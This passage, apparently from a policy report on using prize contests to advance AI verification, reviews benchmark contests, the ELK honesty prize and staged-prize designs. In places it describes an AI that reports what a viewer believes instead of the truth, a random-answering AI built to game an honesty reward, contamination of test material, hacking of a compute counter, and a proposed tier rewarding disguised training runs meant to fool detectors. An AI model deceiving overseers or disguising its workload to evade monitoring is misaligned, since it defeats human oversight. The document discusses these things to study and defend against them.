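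Hidden labels protect a test only if entrants can't query it too often. The ImageNet server allowed two submissions a week. In June 2015 the organisers announced that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in under six months, and asked the team not to take part for a year. Baidu had reported an error rate of 4.58%, slightly lower than Google's 4.82%.

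The limit matters because repeated submissions let an entrant benefit from luck. With 100,000 test photographs and an error rate near 4.6%, luck typically moves a score by about 0.07 percentage points. By a rough calculation, someone who submitted 200 equally good programs and reported only the best score would appear about 0.18 points better than they were, which is most of Baidu's lead over Google. This assumes the programs made independent mistakes, but variants of one program tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. An entrant can also use each score to decide what to try next, which increases it.

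A verification contest would be far more vulnerable to the same trick because its test would be smaller. With 500 recordings and classifiers that are right 90% of the time, the trick would add nearly four percentage points to the score.

The ranking of programs on ImageNet largely held up on new photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected a new test set by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the programs stayed in almost the same order. If years of competition had taught teams to fit the old test, the latest programs should have lost the most accuracy, and they didn't. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the fall to a subtle difference in how the two sets of photographs had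 been selected. They could not account for about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop.

Programs did much worse on different kinds of photographs. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) photographed household objects from odd angles and in odd places for their *ObjectNet* test, and accuracy fell by 40 to 45 percentage points. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) found in *Does Progress on ImageNet Transfer to Real-World Datasets?* that programs with better ImageNet scores were not consistently better at practical tasks, such as identifying animals in pictures from automatic cameras.

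For workload classification, this suggests that a ranking on one set of recordings would probably hold on another set made the same way. The ranking would be much weaker evidence of performance on recordings from a Prover that is trying to disguise its workload, which is the case a Verifier cares about.

### ARC Prize: puzzles nobody has seen

ImageNet contestants could train on about a thousand examples of each category. ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, is meant to measure how well a program handles a rule that is new to it. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The program has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and it gets two attempts.

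*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams competed on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the benchmark, between March and November 2025. The winning team, NVARC, solved 24.03% of the hidden tasks at a cost of about $0.20 per task. The grand prize required 85%, so the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the contest, did not award it.

ARC Prize offered $2 million for 2026 across three tracks, one of them for papers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* lists $275,000 for the top eight scores, $275,000 for the best write-up of a solution and a $150,000 bonus for the first entry to reach 85%. The third track uses ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. Before launch, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* allocated $700,000 of that track's $850,000 to a perfect score, with the money carrying over to the next year if nobody achieved one. It guaranteed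 the other $150,000, half for the final ranking and half for the leaders at two milestones in June and September.

Winners must publish their code under a permissive licence before they learn their official score. Programs have no internet access while the organisers test them, so they can't call commercial models such as GPT or Claude. According to *ARCANA* (2026), which describes a program built under the ARC-AGI-2 rules, entrants get four Nvidia L4 chips for 12 hours, or an average of three minutes for each of the 240 hidden tasks. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, gives the limit for ARC-AGI-3 as nine hours on one larger chip.

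ARC-AGI-3 scores efficiency as well as success. For each level that a program completes:

level score = (actions a human needed / actions the program needed)²

The score is the square of the ratio of the human's action count to the program's, so a program that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight, and thinking between actions does not affect the score. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the human count comes from the second-best of ten first-time players, and that the ratio is squared to keep trial and error from scoring well.

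ARC Prize announced the 2026 results on 4 December. The Fields Model Initiative, a nonprofit research group in Vienna, reported its own success in a press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*. Its entry, led by Yi-Chia Chen, came first among 3,543 teams on ARC-AGI-2 with 91.25%. Four teams passed 85%, and the best contest score had nearly quadrupled in a year. Chen came second among 4,923 teams on ARC-AGI-3, 1.40 percentage points behind the winner and 11.86 ahead of a team from Nvidia.

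### Contest entries against company systems

AI companies test their own models on the ARC Prize benchmarks, so ARC is one of the few places to compare contest entries with in-house research.

| Benchmark and period | Contest entry | AI company's model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2, late 2025 | 24.03%, at $0.20 per task | Gemini 3 Pro: 31% at $0.81 per task, or 54% at $31 with another company's software around it |
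| ARC-AGI-2, 2026 | 91.25% (December) | GPT-5.6: above 90% (July) |
| ARC-AGI-3, mid-2026 | 1.21% (June milestone winner) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 7.8% (July) |
| ARC-AGI-3, autumn 2026 | 16.53% (Banwait, November) | GPT-6 Astra: 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the software around it (September) |

Chollet and colleagues reported the 2025 figures. The newsletter writer Alberto gave the July score on ARC-AGI-2 in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and ARC Prize gave the Astra scores in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Banwait reported his own score and those of the milestone winners.

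On these numbers, the companies led by a few months on the older benchmark and by a wide margin on the newer one. But the companies and the contestants worked under different rules. Astra's runs cost between $17,000 and $48,000. If a chip like the one in the contest rents for $2 an hour, a contestant's nine hours cost $18, about a thousandth of the price of Astra's best run. The companies also take a "semi-private" test, whose tasks have passed through commercial systems and could have leaked, while the final contest ranking uses a fully private one.

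The software around a model, or harness, can matter as much as the model. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. Its other harness preserves the model's reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations, so the model can reuse earlier work. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the other. Its 99.9% score came at a lower reasoning setting.

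OpenAI had complained about this in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's official 7.8% with the 38.3% that OpenAI measured with two settings enabled. The like-for-like gap is probably smaller, because OpenAI's figure looks like a result on the public games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a tripling, but 38.3% is about five times 7.8%. It is almost three times the 13.3% that ARC Prize measured for the same model on the 25 public games, according to *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). A result on public games would not show that the model beats a rival's 30.2% on hidden ones.

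The Decoder reports that Chollet's answer was to allow general settings available to any customer and forbid software made for the benchmark. A verification prize sponsor who wanted to compare entries with a company's own detector would need a similar rule.

Some of the contest's progress also came from companies' in-house research, which contestants could use for free. According to ARC Prize, all three winners of the June milestone ran open models from large companies, either Alibaba's Qwen or Google's Gemma. The winning team, Tufa Labs, said that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images, and that tools it had built by hand made the model worse. The third-place author got his best score after turning off most of what he had added.

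The contest was still useful. Although the companies' systems were stronger, it produced systems that anyone can read, change and run offline on one machine. A government would want these properties in a detector in a rival's data centre. The companies' lead also may not carry over to verification, because they spend heavily on general reasoning, which customers pay for, and few customers want a tamper-resistant power meter.

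### What publishing the code did

The duty to publish let later entrants build on earlier entries. NVARC built on the 2024 winner. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), Case and Danger combined NVARC's program with their own, which contains no neural network and costs a small fraction of a cent per task. Together, the two programs scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard.

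The milestone prizes resemble the compromise that Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment pointed to, in which entrants work in secret for a while and then publish. The June winner scored 1.21%. Banwait's first attempt, adapted from another open project, never got above 0.27% and restarted its games more than 350 times without winning one. He then wrote ordinary code that finds the shapes on the screen and describes them to the model, labelling measurements as facts and guesses as hypotheses to test. By November he had 16.53%. It is hard to say how much the $75,000 in milestone prizes helped. Banwait used the milestone winner as his benchmark, but better open models also appeared in those months, and nobody ran the contest without milestones for comparison.

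The contest's results also suggest that scores on public test material can overstate performance on hidden material. Banwait's program averaged 59.4% on the public games in a single pass and 16.53% on the hidden ones, though the two figures weight the levels differently. The third-placed author in June said that results on the public games were a poor guide to the leaderboard. The Decoder cites a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't.

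A hidden test can also fail without being leaked. If its tasks are too similar to the public ones, a model trained on the public ones can do well without the general ability the test is supposed to measure. While checking Gemini 3, Chollet and colleagues noticed that the model referred to colours by ARC's numbers for them, although the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor colours. They concluded that the model had seen a lot of ARC material in training, but they could not say how much this had raised the scores or whether anyone had done it on purpose.

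If a sponsor recorded 1,000 workloads on one cluster and hid half of them, a classifier could learn the patterns of that cluster's cooling fans and do well on both halves. The hidden half should come from machines, models and disguises that are not in the public half.

### ZPrize

ImageNet and ARC measure whether an answer is right, while ZPrize mostly measures how fast a program gets an answer that known methods can already compute. ZPrize is an industry-funded contest that IFP cites as a precedent. It covers two operations that take up most of the computing time in many zero-knowledge proof systems.

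One of them is multi-scalar multiplication. The Prover has a long list of numbers *a*₁, *a*₂, … and an equally long list of points *P*₁, *P*₂, … on an elliptic curve, a set of points that come with a rule for adding any two of them. It has to compute:

*a*₁*P*₁ + *a*₂*P*₂ + … + *aₙPₙ*

The result is a single point that commits the Prover to the list of numbers without revealing them. Each number may be 253 bits long, and the list may have 67 million entries. Multiplying each point separately, by repeated doubling and adding, takes roughly 380 additions per point. The usual shortcut cuts every number into 16 pieces of up to 16 bits. For each piece, the program sorts the points into buckets by the piece's value, adds up each bucket and then combines the buckets. This needs only about 16 additions per point, plus a comparatively small amount of work at the end. The contestant's remaining task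 is mostly engineering, such as keeping thousands of processor cores busy while the points arrive from memory in an awkward order.

The other operation, the number-theoretic transform, evaluates a polynomial at many points at once. It is the fast Fourier transform used in signal processing, but computed on whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. For a polynomial with 16.8 million coefficients, the direct method takes about 280 trillion multiplications, while the transform takes about 200 million.

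The 2022 ZPrize offered about $4.4 million in prizes and received 32 submissions. It had separate categories for different operations and for hardware such as graphics chips, programmable chips and phones. The organisers supplied a baseline program for each category and timed the entries against it. In the category for multi-scalar multiplication on graphics chips, two teams tied for first place by cutting the time from about 5.9 seconds to 2.5.

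ZPrize's pages summarize the results in three ways: a total improvement of 2,536%, average gains of between 2.3 and 11.3 times, and a gain of up to 150 times in one category. The total adds up percentages from separate categories, so it doesn't measure how much faster any program became. If ten programs each became twice as fast, the same method would give 1,000%. The averages are the most useful figures because they show what a sponsor could expect in a typical category. The 150 is the best case, and a multiple that large may reflect a slow baseline as much as a strong entry. On graphics chips, where engineers had already worked hard on the baseline, the gain was only about 2.3 times.

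In the next edition, entrants in some categories were asked to beat the earlier winners, and the gains were smaller. One would expect smaller gains once the easy improvements are gone, and they don't mean the later contest was worse run.

How far do such gains go towards affordable proofs of AI inference? Suppose multi-scalar multiplication takes 70% of the time needed for a proof. If it becomes 2.3 times as fast, the whole proof takes:

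0.3 + 0.7 / 2.3 = 0.60 of the original time

Anthropic's FlashProve has an overhead of about 72 times. If FlashProve spent its time this way, the improvement would reduce the overhead to about 44 times. Even if the operation took no time, the overhead would be about 22 times.

Redesigning the whole proof can achieve more. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) took just under 15 minutes to prove a run of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At 110 tokens a second, FlashProve is up to 50 times faster per token on a model that does a similar amount of computing per token, though it also used a newer chip. Speeding up a single operation that takes 70% of the time could not have achieved this. A verification prize for faster proofs should therefore time the whole proof and let entrants decide which part to improve.

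A prize for speeding up one operation loses value if people stop using that operation. Multi-scalar multiplication relies on elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break. Thezvi's newsletter *AI #197* reports that in December 2026 three US government bodies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to cryptography that can withstand such computers. Proof systems based on hash functions avoid elliptic curves, although many still use number-theoretic transforms. If the move happens quickly, half of what ZPrize's entrants optimised may be of little use for a treaty that has to last for decades.

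### When the contestants write the test

ZPrize's organisers could choose the problems because the whole industry used the same two operations. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has run since 2020, serves a field with less agreement about what to test. It compares tools for formal verification, such as proving that small changes to an image never alter the label a network gives it. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023), entrants and outsiders propose networks and properties to test, and the entrants vote on which ones count. The organisers then run every tool on rented machines of similar cost.

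Letting contestants propose the problems and vote on them is an easy way to get realistic problems in a small field, where the contestants are most of the people who know what is hard. Each team has a reason to propose problems that suit its own tool. The vote limits this, but it would not stop the teams from jointly leaving out a problem that none of them can solve. In a contest for power meters, the missing problem might be the disguise that matters most, so a sponsor that copied the vote should keep the right to add its own problems.

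The scoring rule is also worth copying. In the 2023 and 2024 contests, a tool earned 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for giving up and minus 150 for a wrong one. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, answering pays only when:

10*p* − 150(1 − *p*) > 0

This means that a tool should answer only when it is at least 94% sure, compared with 33% for a TopCoder challenge.

The organisers don't always know the right answer, however. If a tool claims that a property fails, it has to supply a counterexample, such as an altered image that does change the label, which a computer can check instantly. If a tool claims that the property holds, the organisers can refute it only if another tool finds a counterexample. If every tool wrongly claims that the property holds, they all get the points. In *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks with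 hidden counterexamples, so that they knew the right answer in advance, and found errors in several well-known tools.

Likewise, one recovered training run refutes a claim that a cluster ran only inference, but a report that finds none may only mean that nobody looked in the right place. The organisers of a verification contest could hide their own training runs in some clusters and count how many each team finds.

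### Errors in the answer key

Even when a test has definite answers, errors in the answer key can cause correct responses to be marked wrong. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, estimated that about 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were mistaken. The winner of the 2017 ImageNet contest had an error rate of 2.3%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the contest allowed five guesses per image and used different photographs, but they suggest that the last few contests partly measured how well programs reproduced the labellers' habits.

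Harder tests have had worse flaws. FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems that specialists wrote for Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, as part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Few people can check problems at that level, and while models were failing nearly all of the hardest ones, an error in the answer key was hard to distinguish from a question the models couldn't solve.

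SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks, called "Verified" because they had been through a round of human checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A fully correct set of solutions could therefore have lost up to 16 points out of 100. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the tasks in training.

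Both audits came long after companies had started quoting the scores. A late audit is a bigger problem for a prize, because the sponsor pays out only once and the margins can be small, like the 1.40 points between first and second place on ARC-AGI-3. Before announcing a winner, a sponsor could pay experts to examine the cases that every entry got wrong, since errors in the answer key tend to be concentrated there. For workload classification, those cases would be either mislabelled recordings or disguises that worked against every entry.

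## Problems without an agreed test: expert judging and staged targets

OpenAI and Epoch could correct their tests because experts agreed on what a right answer looked like. Nobody has an answer key for a claim such as "this training run only made the model better aligned". A sponsor that wants progress on such a problem can ask experts to judge the entries, or pay for intermediate steps it can test.

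### Paying for ideas that nobody can yet break

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit unrelated to ARC Prize, ran a contest on a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Suppose an AI watches video from a camera guarding a diamond and predicts what the camera will show next. A thief takes the diamond and covers the camera with a screen that shows the diamond still in place. The AI may have worked out what happened, but if people trained it by rewarding answers that looked right to them, it may have learned to answer as a person watching the video would. The center asked entrants for a training method that makes the AI report what it knows.

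Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* described a contest in which the organisers judged proposals by argument, because no experiment could show that a method would work on a future AI. They had already published a list of counterexamples, or imagined situations where a training method would produce a dishonest AI. An entrant could win $5,000 with a method that survived every counterexample on the list, even if the organisers could break it with a new one. An idea that was new to them and seemed promising enough, or that took a new idea to break, could win $50,000. The organisers also paid for new counterexamples. They could add counterexamples to the list during the contest, so later entries might have to survive more of them.

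One group of entrants suggested rewarding the AI for answers that depend on what is really happening. An AI that only repeats what a viewer would believe would get less reward, because it gives the same answer whether the diamond is there or a screen is hiding its absence. The organisers' counterexample was an AI that answers at random, using its hidden knowledge only as a source of random numbers, so that its answers would also vary without being any more honest.

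The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, plus 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. The organisers were pleased with the quality of the entries and found some new tricks and counterexamples, but most entrants had explored approaches the organisers had already considered. They wrote that they had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. They also admitted making many fuzzy judgment calls and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

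Later research that builds on a winning proposal is hard to find. The organisation's next paper, on when one may treat quantities as independent, took up a different approach to ELK. In 2026 the organisation described its earlier prizes as "more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". But teaching was an explicit aim of the contest, and it may have done better at that. One winner, Jacob Hilton, now works at the organisation and helps to run its current contest, though he might have joined anyway. A field as small as AI verification could value a prize for its teaching alone.

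Interest in judged prizes can also fade. An earlier prize for AI alignment research, held between 2017 and 2019, drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in successive rounds. Its organisers said the two bottlenecks were a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run the contest.

The counterexample rule would suit the paper stage of IFP's grand challenge. The consortium could publish a list of known ways to cheat, pay a small sum for any verification design that withstands all of them, and pay again for each new way to cheat. This gives entrants a clearer target than "the best design". But a design that passes could still be vulnerable to methods not on the list, and the quality of the list depends on the people who write it.

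### Asking for data instead of arguments

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which ran from June to October 2022, was a contest to find important tasks on which larger language models did worse than smaller ones. Larger models usually do better, and exceptions might reveal that ordinary training produces harmful tendencies. Entrants submitted a dataset, a chart of how models of different sizes performed on it, and an argument for why the task mattered. The organisers could check the chart by computer but needed people to judge the argument.

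*Inverse Scaling* (2023) describes a prize pool of up to $250,000, with a grand prize of $100,000, five second prizes of $20,000 and ten third prizes of $5,000. There were two rounds, and reviewers gave first-round entrants feedback and results on further models so that they could improve their entries. *Inverse Scaling Prize*, the announcement of the first-round winners, reports 43 submissions and four third prizes. *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners* reports more than 80 submissions and 11 third prizes across both rounds, one more third prize than planned. The judges awarded no second or grand prize because they had not found a robust problem of major long-term importance. The awards totaled $55,000, or 22% of the pool.

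In one winning task, hindsight neglect, models had to judge whether somebody had been right to take a bet, given the odds. In all the worked examples, good bets had won and bad bets had lost. Larger models tended to learn the wrong rule from these examples and judge the bet by its outcome.

Many of the winning results did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models and found that on six of the eleven tasks, performance fell and then rose as models grew. When the prompt included one worked example, the trend became U-shaped or flat on all the tasks that had shown inverse scaling. GPT-4 later reversed the trend on the hindsight neglect task, according to a comment under *Inverse Scaling Prize Second Round Winners*.

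Even so, other researchers got more use out of this contest than out of the ELK prize, because they could run the winning datasets on new models and find out within weeks that a result no longer held. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) also drew on the prize's findings to build tasks on which models do worse the longer they reason.

A verification sponsor could copy this by asking entrants for a disguised training run, submitted as a program that anyone can execute, together with the power recordings it produces. The experts would then only have to judge whether a real cheat would bother with the disguise. Researchers could rerun the program on each new chip to see whether the disguise still worked.

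### Turning part of the question into a score

By 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had found a part of its problem for which a computer could score solutions. Winer (2026) explains in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that ARC hopes eventually to calculate from a model's internal workings how often it would fail catastrophically, and then train it to fail less. Testing alone can't do this for rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one input in a billion, a million random tests have only a 0.1% chance of including such an input.

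The White-Box Estimation Challenge starts with a far simpler case. It uses small networks with random weights that nobody has trained to do anything. An input *X*, which is a list of random numbers, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers by a table of weights *W* and replaces negative results with zero:

*h*₀ = *X*

*h*ₗ = max(*W*ₗ*h*ₗ₋₁, 0)

Entrants write a program that receives the weights and estimates the average output of the last layer over all possible inputs. The obvious method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte, Winer and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that instead calculates the averages mathematically from the weights. This method beats sampling on wide networks but breaks down as the number of layers grows.

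AIcrowd, the company that hosts the contest, gives the scoring rule. A program's score is its mean squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget it used, and lower is better. The rule treats sampling neatly. If a program averages *N* random runs, its error is some constant *c* divided by *N*. If the budget allows *M* runs, the score is:

(*c* / *N*) × (*N* / *M*) = *c* / *M*

The number of runs cancels out, so a simple sampler can't improve its score by doing more or fewer runs, only by using a better method. A floor on the multiplier stops inaccurate programs from winning just because they use very little compute. The final ranking uses networks that no entrant has seen.

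The Alignment Research Center wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best methods to avoid sampling altogether, but the contest did not go as expected.

| Round in 2026 | Network | Prize money | Best-performing methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up, from May | 256 wide, 8 layers | None | Variants of the organisers' own method, combined with trained networks |
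| Phase 1, June to July | 256 wide, 32 layers | $50,000 | Mostly variations of sampling |
| Phase 2, closed 17 October | 1,024 wide, 16 layers | $100,000 | No results found |

For the second phase, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help methods that don't sample. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) also lists many new restrictions on code. The contest relies on a program that counts each entry's computing steps, and the organisers had warned from the start that people could hack this counter. In the first phase, entrants could do uncounted work in other software, with a penalty for each second it took. The new rules forbid that, along with background threads, compiled code and any tampering with the counter. A participant wrote on the contest's forum that the winners would be announced on 15 November, but no results appear to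 have come out by early December.

The organisers used expert judgment as well as the score. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) sets aside $30,000 of the $150,000 in main prizes for the best algorithmic ideas. Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) says experts will award this money at their discretion and are less interested in methods that depend on heavy sampling or finely tuned constants. Entrants may use AI to write their code and reports, but must disclose this and label as guesswork any explanation they have not checked. In a forum thread, *Phase 1 Report, Submission 327801*, the organisers asked for reports with more of a human touch, to make them easier for reviewers to follow.

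The Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* turns another vague question into a score. AIMO, the AI Mathematical Olympiad, is a yearly contest for AI systems that solve mathematics problems. The challenge asks entrants to tell whether a model solved a problem by sound reasoning or by relying on a superficial pattern. To create an answer key, the organisers vary the problem and check whether the model still solves it. They call a model robust if it passes every check and spurious if it fails at least one in a way that reveals reliance on such a pattern. Entries compete on accuracy, with a separate ranking for models of under 10 billion parameters. Entrants could borrow up to 128 Nvidia H200 chips after submitting a one-page proposal. Submissions closed on 25 October 2026, and the organisers scheduled a workshop for 11 December.

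A failed check proves that a model relied on a pattern, but a model labelled "robust" in the answer key may rely on one that the organisers didn't think of. The practice set also covers every type of model in the final test. This makes the contest fairer to entrants, but an AI verification contest would need a final test with types missing from the practice set, since a Prover can choose a disguise that the Verifier has never seen.

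A sponsor could build a similar proxy for "training only to improve alignment". It could carry out some training runs that make a model safer and others that make it more capable, and ask entrants to tell the two kinds apart using limited records. A high score would be encouraging, but many real training runs make a model both safer and more capable.

### Ideas from AI agents

Once a question has a score, a sponsor may no longer need outsiders to work on it. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on its automated alignment researchers, AI agents that do alignment research inside the company. An agent can test one idea after another against a score without prize money, an entry form or a deadline. The Alignment Research Center said it held its contest partly because language models were increasingly able to make progress on such tasks, and people seem to have used these models for many of the warm-up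 entries.

In-house AI agents could most easily replace the kind of entry that disappointed the ELK judges, a reasonable idea that the sponsor had already considered. If most of the 197 proposals repeat approaches the sponsor already knows, an AI model could probably produce many of them for much less than $274,000. A contest can still bring in ideas that the sponsor's models tend not to produce, and people who later join the field. Without a reliable score, the sponsor would also still need judges, who would take longer to assess a thousand machine-written proposals than 197 human ones.

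### The arithmetic of paying in stages

Staged prizes help when the final goal is too far away to attract anyone. Suppose a problem has three steps, and a team has an independent 30% chance of completing each one. Its chance of completing all three is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

If the team is sure to be paid on success, a single $1 million prize for the final step is worth $27,000 to it on average. The sponsor could instead split the same purse into tiers of $100,000, $200,000 and $700,000:

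0.3 × $100,000 + 0.09 × $200,000 + 0.027 × $700,000 = $66,900

Suppose each step costs $20,000 to attempt, and the team attempts each later step only if the previous one succeeded. Its average cost is then $20,000 × (1 + 0.3 + 0.09), or $27,800. With the single prize it would lose $800 on average, so it should not enter. With tiers it would gain $39,100 on average. Tiers also raise its chance of winning something from 2.7% to 30%, which matters to a small company that can't afford to gamble.

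Part of this gain comes from the sponsor now expecting to pay out $66,900 instead of $27,000, even though the purse is the same size. A single prize would have to be about $2.5 million to be worth as much to the team.

Tiers also add less when the first step is the main obstacle. If solving it raised the chance of success at each later step to 60%, the single prize would be worth $108,000 and the tiers $141,600. The tiers would then be worth about 1.3 times as much, compared with 2.5 times before.

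The sponsor can gain more by making winners publish their work after each tier. Suppose three teams attempt the problem, each with the chances given above. If they work separately, there is an 8% chance that at least one of them completes all three steps. If every team can start the next step from the best published result, only one of the three has to succeed each time. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66% per step, which gives:

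0.657 × 0.657 × 0.657 = 28%

This assumes that the teams' attempts stay independent, and sharing makes that less likely. In Boudreau and Lakhani's experiment, people who could immediately copy one another tried fewer approaches.

### Four ways to set the stages

**Harder versions of one problem.** From 1991, RSA Laboratories, the research arm of a security company, published large numbers that were each the product of two secret primes, and offered money to anyone who could find the primes. Much of the internet's encryption depended on such primes being hard to find, but checking an answer takes one multiplication. A 2001 list offered eight prizes, from $10,000 for a 576-bit number to $200,000 for a 2,048-bit number. Teams won the $10,000 prize in 2003 and the next, for a 640-bit number, in 2005. RSA Laboratories ended the challenge in 2007, having paid $30,000 of the $635,000 on the list.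 Researchers factored the 768-bit number two years later, too late for its $50,000 prize.

The unclaimed prizes still showed how far the best public methods were from breaking the keys then in use. Designers of ciphers and hash functions can set similar targets by offering prizes for breaking weakened versions of their designs. A hash function scrambles data in repeated rounds, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to break. In 2021 the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the Ethereum blockchain, offered bounties for breaking reduced-round versions of several hash functions meant for zero-knowledge proofs. Researchers collected several of the bounties.

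The difficulty of a power-meter challenge could depend on how much training the Prover hides. A sponsor could pay for detecting a hidden run that uses 30% of a cluster's computing, then 10%, then 3%. If nobody claimed the 3% prize, negotiators would learn roughly what an agreement could enforce.

**Steps that build on one another.** The Vesuvius Challenge began in March 2023 with the goal of reading papyrus scrolls that the eruption of Vesuvius carbonised in AD 79. The scrolls are too fragile to unroll, so scientists scanned them with X-rays. Somebody then had to trace each layer of papyrus through the scan, flatten it on a computer and detect ink that looks almost the same as the charred papyrus around it.

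The main prize was $700,000 for reading four passages by the end of 2023, but the organisers also paid for smaller steps. One contestant, Casey Handmer, noticed a faint cracked texture where there was ink. Luke Farritor, a student, trained a model on that texture and won $40,000 for finding the first letters, which formed a word. Youssef Nader won $10,000 for finding the same word with a different method. Farritor and Nader then teamed up with Julian Schilliger, who had built software for tracing the layers, and the three won the main prize in February 2024 for recovering more than 2,000 characters of text.

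Some of the most useful payments were small. *Open Source Prizes Awarded*, from the project's newsletter, describes a $3,000 prize for a mapping tool that the organisers had requested, and another for about 70 square centimetres of traced papyrus and a ready-to-run program. The organisers also hired people to trace papyrus by hand and gave the results to every contestant. This work was necessary but slow, and it was unlikely to win anyone the main prize, so it made sense to pay for it directly. ARC Prize's milestone prizes likewise pay for published code midway through a contest.

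Progress after the main prize was slower. The organisers' next goal was to read 90% of four scrolls in 2024, and nobody managed it. In May 2025 they awarded $60,000 for the first title read inside a rolled scroll, *On Vices* by the philosopher Philodemus. The 2023 winners had read about 5% of one scroll, and tracing the rest automatically proved to be a separate hard problem.

**Repeated contests with a rising bar.** DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles.

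| Year | Course | Finalists | Finished | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | About 140 miles of desert | 15 | None; the best covered just over 7 miles | $1 million, unclaimed |
| 2005 | 132 miles of desert | 23 | 5 | $2 million |
| 2007 | About 60 miles of mock city streets with traffic | 11 | 6 | $3.5 million for the top three |

DARPA could see what the teams achieved before choosing the next obstacle, so it didn't have to write the city test in 2004, when no vehicle could cross a desert. This approach suits a field that doesn't yet have an agreed final test, though teams have to trust that there will be another contest. The races also built up a group of experienced engineers. Google hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the driverless car project it began in 2009. A paid driverless taxi service was still years away, so even the last race tested something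 well short of a usable product.

**Funded elimination rounds.** For the 2007 race, DARPA also gave 11 teams up to $1 million each in advance, while others entered at their own expense. The Longitude Prize on Dementia, a British contest for devices that help people with dementia live independently, gave 24 teams £80,000 each, then five finalists £300,000 each, and reserved £1 million for the winner. About 77% of the £4.42 million total went to teams before the final decision. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge paid seven semifinal winners $2 million each before the final.

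Money given in advance works like a grant that the sponsor can stop after each round. It lets poorer teams compete, which matters if every team needs a cluster, but the sponsor again has to choose whom to back before anyone has met the goal. IFP's grand challenge would take this form.

### When an early stage rewards the wrong thing

A team can pass an early test with a method that will never reach the final goal. For example, the first phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge offered $40,000 for the best scores alone, and much of that money will go to sampling methods if the final checks confirm the pattern AIcrowd reported. The organisers wanted to move away from sampling because it can't find very rare failures. They could change the networks for the second phase, but they had already promised the first-phase money.

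The same could happen with power meters. Kimpson and colleagues showed that, in the worst case, even a perfect meter can't rule out hidden work larger than the machine's whole declared capacity. A prize for the most accurate power-only classifier on honest recordings might therefore lead the field to spend a year on a method that a determined Prover can defeat. An early tier is safer if its result is useful on its own, or if it tests whether the final goal is possible.

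### A possible sequence for workload classification

The tiers below are an example for a $1 million purse. The thresholds and amounts are invented, and no organisation has proposed this sequence.

| Tier and prize | Task | Useful even if nobody passes the next tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1: $50,000 | Tell training from inference when the operator is honest, on chips and models that are not in the practice data | A public set of labelled recordings and a baseline classifier |
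| 2: $150,000, shared | Disguise training so that the tier 1 winner labels it inference, while keeping at least half the normal training speed | A catalogue of disguises and what each costs the cheat |
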